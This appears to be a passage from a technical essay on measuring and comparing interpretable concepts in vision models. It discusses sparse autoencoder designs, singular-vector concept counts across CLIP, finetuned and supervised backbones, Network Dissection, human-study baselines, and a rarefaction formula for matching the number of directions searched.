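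*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* also uses TopK. It found that between 23% and 38% of its units had a match in a separately trained SAE, and it attributes part of the remainder to new features that appear only when several models train together. But if two ordinary SAEs trained on the same vision model also shared only about 30% of their features, ordinary variation between SAEs would account for the unmatched units. The 30% figure comes from much larger SAEs trained on language models, so it may not apply here. Training a second ordinary SAE on each vision model would show whether it does.

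The design of the SAE can also matter more than the model it analyses. Chiaburu and colleagues trained three SAE designs on three encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised ViT) with three sets of photographs, making 27 combinations. Their description scores, which are based on a language model's predictions of the units' activity, average 0.35 for matching pursuit, 0.26 for the older design and 0.08 for TopK. The averages by encoder range only from 0.19 for the supervised ViT to 0.26 for DINOv2. A researcher who used different designs for two encoders could easily mistake the effect of the designs for a difference between the encoders.

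Good reconstruction does not guarantee a high description score. All 27 SAEs reproduced at least 89% of the variance in the activations, yet none had an average description score above 0.44. The scores may be low partly because the language model works from captions of small image patches, which lose visual detail. Chiaburu and colleagues checked the score against 16 people who described two of the units and predicted their activity. The people's scores and the language model's correlated at 0.62, but with only 14 images the 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

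These problems affect some methods more than others. A comparison that starts from a direction fitted to labelled images, or from a singular vector of the classifier, needs no SAE. Kondapaneni and colleagues' regression needs a factorisation to get the features it predicts, but it predicts them from the other model's raw activations. An SAE is most useful for finding features that nobody has labelled. A feature found this way deserves more trust if it appears again in a second run.

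### From a shared label to the same effect

None of these studies matches features across zero-shot, finetuned and supervised models with the same backbone. The tests below would do this for a concept such as "dog", in order from weakest to strongest evidence.

1. **Check the label.** Find a direction in each model that passes for "dog" on images that played no part in choosing it. If one model has no such direction, try a trained linear probe before concluding that the concept is missing.

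2. **Correlate the scores on the same images.** Calculate the correlation separately for images with dogs and images without them, because the label alone produces a positive correlation over the full set. Use several hundred images of each kind, from more than one source. If both correlations are near zero, the models share the concept but probably not the feature.

3. **Search the whole representation.** The best direction for "dog" in one model may combine two features that the other keeps apart. Train a regression to predict the first model's dog scores from all the second model's activations, test it on new images, and repeat in the other direction. Retrained copies of the same model provide a realistic maximum for the correlation, and an untrained network provides a minimum.

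4. **Change one thing in the image.** Grass and dogs often appear together, so two directions can have correlated scores even if one responds to the grass. Edited pairs of photographs, like the ones Klotz and colleagues made, can separate the two. Removing the dog should lower both scores by similar amounts, and replacing the grass with sand should change neither.

5. **Remove the feature from both models.** Replace each image's score along the direction v with the average score m:

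   h′ = h − (h · v − m)v

   In the last layer, the effect on the class scores follows directly from the linear head:

   change in score(k) = −(h · v − m) × (W(k) · v)

The first factor depends only on the image, and step 2 has already compared it between the models. (For a zero-shot model, h is the representation after scaling to length one.) The second factor depends only on the class and shows which classes' scores rise and fall when the feature is removed. Since all three models have the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, one can correlate this factor across them. Two models use the direction in the same way if removing it mainly changes the scores for dog breeds in both, but not if it changes the scores for dog breeds in one and for "lawn mower" and "croquet ball" in the other. The correlation should be clearly higher than for pairs of directions that encode unrelated concepts. This shortcut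 doesn't work in earlier layers, where one has to run the rest of the network after each removal.

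## Comparing concept counts across architectures

In the first version of their study, Crabbé and colleagues found more of Broden's concepts in a ViT-B/16 trained on class labels (635) than in OpenAI's zero-shot ResNet-50 (507). But on every backbone where the two kinds of model can be compared, OpenAI's zero-shot model has more concepts than the supervised one. The backbone can therefore affect the count more than whether a model was trained on captions or labels.

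| Backbone | Supervised | Zero-shot, OpenAI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 418 | 507 | 89 |
| ViT-B/16 | 635 | 702 | 67 |
| Difference | 217 | 195 | |

Switching from labels to captions adds at most 89 concepts here, while switching from the ResNet to the transformer adds about 200. The training images can also change the count a lot. A zero-shot ResNet-50 trained on YFCC-15M has 652 concepts, which is 145 more than OpenAI's and slightly more than the supervised transformer has.

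A new backbone can change how many directions there are to test, which layer they come from and how closely concepts line up with them. These changes in measurement might explain why the figures are higher for transformers than for convolutional networks. Mahner and colleagues found no significant effect of architecture on how widely a model's features recur in other models, which is another reason to check the measurement before concluding that transformers represent more concepts.

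### The number of directions

The number of directions that can be tested by counting singular vectors is at most the smaller dimension of the linear head. For ImageNet, this maximum is the smaller of 1,000 (the number of classes) and the width of the representation.

Radford and colleagues list the widths of OpenAI's CLIP models. The supervised transformers come from the torchvision library, and PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vision_transformer* shows a head that maps 768 numbers to 1,000 classes. These widths give the following maximum numbers of directions:

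| Backbone | Zero-shot and finetuned | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 (width 1,024) | 1,000 |
| ResNet-101 | 512 | 512 |
| ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 | 512 | 768 |
| ViT-L/14 | 768 | no model |

The figures for the supervised ResNets assume that Crabbé and colleagues kept CLIP's widths when they trained the same modified architecture on labels.

Testing more directions can raise a concept count but never lower it, since a concept counts if any one direction passes. Zero-shot and finetuned models with the same backbone have equally many directions, so this bias doesn't affect the drop in concepts after finetuning. With the ViT-B backbones, the supervised model has 50% more directions than the zero-shot one but fewer concepts. The number of directions therefore can't explain the zero-shot models' higher counts, and may make the gap look smaller than it is.

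The bias does cast doubt on another result. OpenAI's finetuned transformers have fewer concepts than the supervised ones (80 fewer for ViT-B/16 and 2 fewer for ViT-B/32), but they also have only 512 directions to search, while the supervised ones have 768. That could account for some or all of the difference. The finetuned ResNets also have fewer concepts than the supervised ones, but they probably have the same number of directions, so that result needs another explanation.

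The number of directions also can't explain why OpenAI's ResNet-50 has so few concepts. It has about 1,000 directions, more than either ViT-B/16 in the table at the start, but the fewest concepts of the three zero-shot and supervised models just compared. OpenAI's ResNet-101 has about half as many directions as the ResNet-50 but only 18 fewer concepts, although its extra layers may have offset a larger loss of concepts from having fewer directions.

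The number of classes also affects the concept count. With a classifier for 365 kinds of place, the same CLIP encoder would have at most 365 directions, so its concept count would probably fall. Singular-vector counts are therefore comparable only between models whose heads have the same classes.

### Pooling, projection and training recipe

The last convolutional layer of a ResNet produces a grid of activations, which the network combines into a single vector. A standard ResNet averages each unit over the whole grid. CLIP's ResNets instead use attention pooling, which weights the locations differently for each image. An attention layer sets these weights by using the average as the query and comparing it with every location.

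Pooling could change a concept count even if the convolutional layers stayed the same. On a 7 × 7 grid, a dog that fills one location contributes 1/49, or 2%, of a plain average. Attention pooling can give that location more weight. This matters for Broden because a photograph counts as a positive image for "dog" however small the dog is. Crabbé and colleagues controlled for pooling in their ResNet comparison by training supervised ResNets with CLIP's modifications.

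The transformers, which use public weights, differ slightly from CLIP's, although their architectures were described as identical. Both kinds of transformer summarise the image in a class token, an extra vector that the network processes along with the image patches. The torchvision head takes the token's 768 numbers directly, while CLIP uses a learned matrix to reduce them to 512. This projection discards 256 dimensions, so a concept could be readable from the class token but not from CLIP's final vector.

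Measuring CLIP's class token before the projection wouldn't by itself give more directions. If P is the projection and W the zero-shot head, the class scores depend on the token through the product WP, which has at most 512 nonzero singular values. Getting more than 512 directions, up to 768, requires a new head trained on the class token itself.

The supervised models also had different training recipes. Crabbé and colleagues trained their ResNets on randomly cropped and flipped images. The torchvision transformers were trained with a modified version of the recipe for DeiT, a family of transformers designed to train on ImageNet without extra images. The gap of 217 concepts between the supervised ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 could come from the backbone, the recipe or both.

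A small change in training can alter which concepts a network detects. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. Accuracy fell only from about 50.0% to 49.2%, but the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, a change that a total count could hide.

The choice of layer also affects which kinds of concept are counted. In the first layer of an AlexNet trained on places, people agreed on a description for 57 units, of which 36 responded to colours and 2 to objects. In the last convolutional layer, they agreed on a description for 194 units, of which 12 responded to colours and 114 to objects. Zhou and colleagues also found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers of VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet. A count from the final layer can therefore miss colours and textures that a network represents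 in earlier layers, and some architectures may lose them at an earlier layer than others.

### What Network Dissection found

Network Dissection counts concepts that match single units, so the number of classes doesn't limit the count. Zhou and colleagues used the method to compare the last convolutional layers of five architectures. ResNet had the most distinct concepts, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet.

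Deeper networks seem to have more interpretable units, but depth doesn't fully explain the ranking. DenseNet-161 ranks below ResNet-152 despite having more layers, as does GoogLeNet compared with VGG-16.

When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of concepts by the number of units, VGG had the highest ratio. The last convolutional layer has 512 units in VGG-16 and 2,048 in ResNet-152, so ResNet would need four times as many concepts as VGG to match its ratio. Zhou and colleagues prefer the total number of concepts because it better reflects the range that a network detects.

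#### Making AlexNet wider

To test the effect of width, Zhou and colleagues tripled AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units. They also removed the fully connected layers, averaged each unit over the image and connected the averages directly to the class scores. After training on photographs of places, this network had many more distinct concepts than the standard AlexNet, and its accuracy was within about half a percentage point of the standard network's. When they also tripled the earlier layers, except the first, they found more concepts throughout the network. Widening the last convolutional layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not add a significant number of concepts.

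The increase at 768 units may not be due to width alone, because the new network also had a different classifier and pooling method. The plateau beyond 768 is easier to interpret. Zhou and colleagues suggest that AlexNet can't separate more concepts, or that recognising places doesn't require more. Broden's vocabulary is unlikely to be the limit, since ResNet matched more of it. Chance matches can't have added many concepts, because the count would then have kept rising with more than a thousand extra units.

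The plateau also shows that dividing by width is a poor correction. If a layer grows from 768 to 2,048 units and still detects the same concepts, its ratio of concepts to units falls by 63%. When more units do add concepts, the total count has the opposite problem because it is biased toward wider layers. Plotting the count at several widths shows both effects.

#### Concepts that don't line up with units

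Random rotation and batch normalisation both lowered AlexNet's count, so one architecture could score higher than another just because its concepts line up more closely with its units.

Yet ResNet and DenseNet both use batch normalisation and rank above the other three networks, whose original versions don't use it. The effect of batch normalisation in one architecture therefore doesn't reliably predict how others rank. Transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales each image's activations separately, so the AlexNet result may not apply to them.

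### Each architecture needs its own baseline

Architecture can also affect the score a model gets by chance, as it did in a test with people. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared nine vision models and found no practically relevant differences in how well people understood their units. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. They were right 83% of the time for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32.

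Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated this test for the two models but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of each unit's ranking. These images contain little information about what the unit responds to, so participants should have scored about 50%. Instead, they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. They could often rule out the wrong answer from the images that activated the unit weakly. Colin and colleagues calculated that people scored 27 points above these baseline scores for ViT-B/32 and 23 points above for ResNet-50, which reverses the original ranking.

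An untrained ResNet-50 and an untrained ViT-B/16 could have different concept counts, so each trained model needs a baseline from an untrained network of the same architecture.

Colin and colleagues also designed a test that avoids the two-image choice. They trained sparse autoencoders on six transformers and asked people to click where a feature would be active in a new image. Scores run from 0 to 100, with 50 as chance. The median score was 86 for a supervised ViT-B/16, 79.7 for CLIP's ViT-B/16 and 80.3 for a smaller supervised transformer, ViT-S/16. Using a smaller model thus lowered the score about as much as training on captions instead of labels.

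CLIP's lower score is compatible with its higher concept count, because a model can encode more named concepts and still have individual features that people find harder to locate. Colin and colleagues also report that the original supervised models did better on the other main test, in which people described a feature in words.

One study compared vision models of different widths using the same 559 ImageNet images, selecting the three autoencoder features that mattered most to each model's prediction for each image. ViT-S had 3,840 features and the other models had 7,680, but each model contributed 1,677 image-feature pairs. This selection method keeps a model from gaining an advantage just by having more features to test. It doesn't produce a concept count, however, because it ignores features that matter little for those images.

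### A procedure for comparing models

1. Use the same backbone wherever possible, with the same pooling, output width, training images and recipe. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) comes close to this for CLIP and DINO, which learns from images without captions. It trained a ViT-B/16 with each method on the same 10 million images. Linear classifiers fitted to the two encoders reached similar ImageNet accuracies, 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO. Counting the concepts in these encoders would test the effect of language with few other differences, though it wouldn't compare captions with class labels.

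2. Take the representations from equivalent points. For CLIP and torchvision's ViT-B models, this could be the 768 numbers of the class token. Train a new ImageNet head on each frozen encoder in the same way, then use the singular vectors of both heads.

3. Match the number of directions. Draw a random subset from the model with more directions, as large as the other model's full set, and count the concepts that still pass. Repeat this at least 100 times and report the average and the spread.

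4. Plot the concept count against the number of directions for each model. If one curve is higher throughout, the ranking doesn't depend on where the search stops. If the curves cross, neither model has more concepts in general. A curve that is still rising at its end suggests that more directions would find more concepts.

5. Fit a linear probe for each concept and score it on separate images, to see whether a difference remains when concepts needn't line up with particular directions. Longer representations give probes more room to overfit. As a check, reduce all the representations to the same width by keeping the directions along which unlabelled images vary most. Rescale the numbers first, or CLIP's outlier features may dominate.

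6. Repeat the probes at several depths, such as a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each network. Average the grid locations of a ResNet and the patches of a transformer to get one vector per image, so that pooling is the same. Intermediate layers have no ImageNet head of their own, so singular vectors aren't available there without further training.

7. Report each of Broden's six categories separately, for the trained models and their untrained copies.

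### Reducing 768 directions to 512

The average count in step 3 can also come from a formula. Suppose a concept passes along m of a model's D directions. The chance that a random subset of k directions includes at least one of them is

1 − C(D − m, k) / C(D, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding up these chances over all concepts gives the average count. Ecologists use the same calculation, called rarefaction, to compare numbers of species when one survey collected more samples than another.

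The example below uses the supervised ViT-B/16, which has 635 concepts and 768 directions. The numbers of passing directions are invented.

| Passing directions per concept | Concepts | Chance of remaining with 512 directions | Expected to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 66.7% | 80.0 |
| 2 | 80 | 88.9% | 71.1 |
| 3 | 60 | 96.3% | 57.8 |
| 4 | 50 | 98.8% | 49.4 |
| 10 | 325 | over 99.9% | 325.0 |
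| Total | 635 | | 583 |

With 512 directions, the supervised model has about 583 concepts instead of 635. The zero-shot model then has 119 more concepts than the supervised model, up from 67, and the finetuned model has 28 fewer, down from 80. The formula gives an average of 369 concepts with 128 directions and 486 with 256, so the number of concepts is still rising at 768 directions.

The published count puts bounds on the matched count, even without the real number of directions along which each concept passed. If every concept passed along only one direction, two thirds of the 635 would remain on average, or about 423. If every concept passed along many directions, nearly all would remain. The matched count must therefore average between 423 and 635, so the zero-shot model must lead by between 67 and 279 concepts.

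The order of the finetuned and supervised models is less certain. After matching, the finetuned ViT-B/16 could be between 80 concepts behind the supervised one and 132 ahead. For ViT-B/32, the supervised model leads by only two concepts, so a drop of three in its count would put the finetuned model ahead.

Random subsets show how many concepts a search over fewer directions would find, but not how many the model would have encoded if trained with a narrower representation. Training might have fitted the same concepts into 512 directions, in which case the correction is too large.

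Another option is to keep the 512 directions with the largest singular values. In Crabbé and colleagues' models, ranking directions by singular value gave nearly the same order as ranking them by importance, which also takes the images' representations into account (the rank correlation was 0.96). But the number of directions kept could affect how the models rank. When Crabbé and colleagues removed more than 80% of the directions, the supervised models lost ImageNet accuracy much faster than the zero-shot and finetuned ones. Supervised models might therefore do worse in a comparison of the top 100 directions than in one of the top 512. Plotting concept counts against the number of directions kept, with one curve for random directions and another for the top-ranked ones, would show whether that number affects the comparison.

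### Comparisons that remain unsound

The supervised ViT-B/16 and OpenAI's zero-shot ResNet-50 differ in backbone, training images and supervision, so matching directions can't separate the effects of the three. Probes could show that one model encodes more of Broden's concepts than the other, but not why.

The supervised ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 share their training images and labels, but their training recipes differ. Using one recipe for both would remove that difference, but a recipe that works well for a ResNet may work badly for a transformer. A better test would be to tune the recipe for each architecture, train several copies of each, and compare models with similar accuracy. This would compare each architecture at its best, though the recipes would still differ.

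Layer-by-layer comparisons between a ResNet and a transformer are also uncertain, because a layer halfway through one has no exact counterpart in the other. Comparing each model's best layer avoids the need to match layers. A model with more layers to choose from has more chances of a high score, so the researcher should test the same number of layers in each model and choose the best one using images not used for the final score.

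No correction can isolate the effect of captions on the concept count for ViT-L/14, because the study has no supervised model with that backbone. Comparing ViT-L/14 with the supervised ViT-B/16 would mix the effect of captions with that of a larger network.
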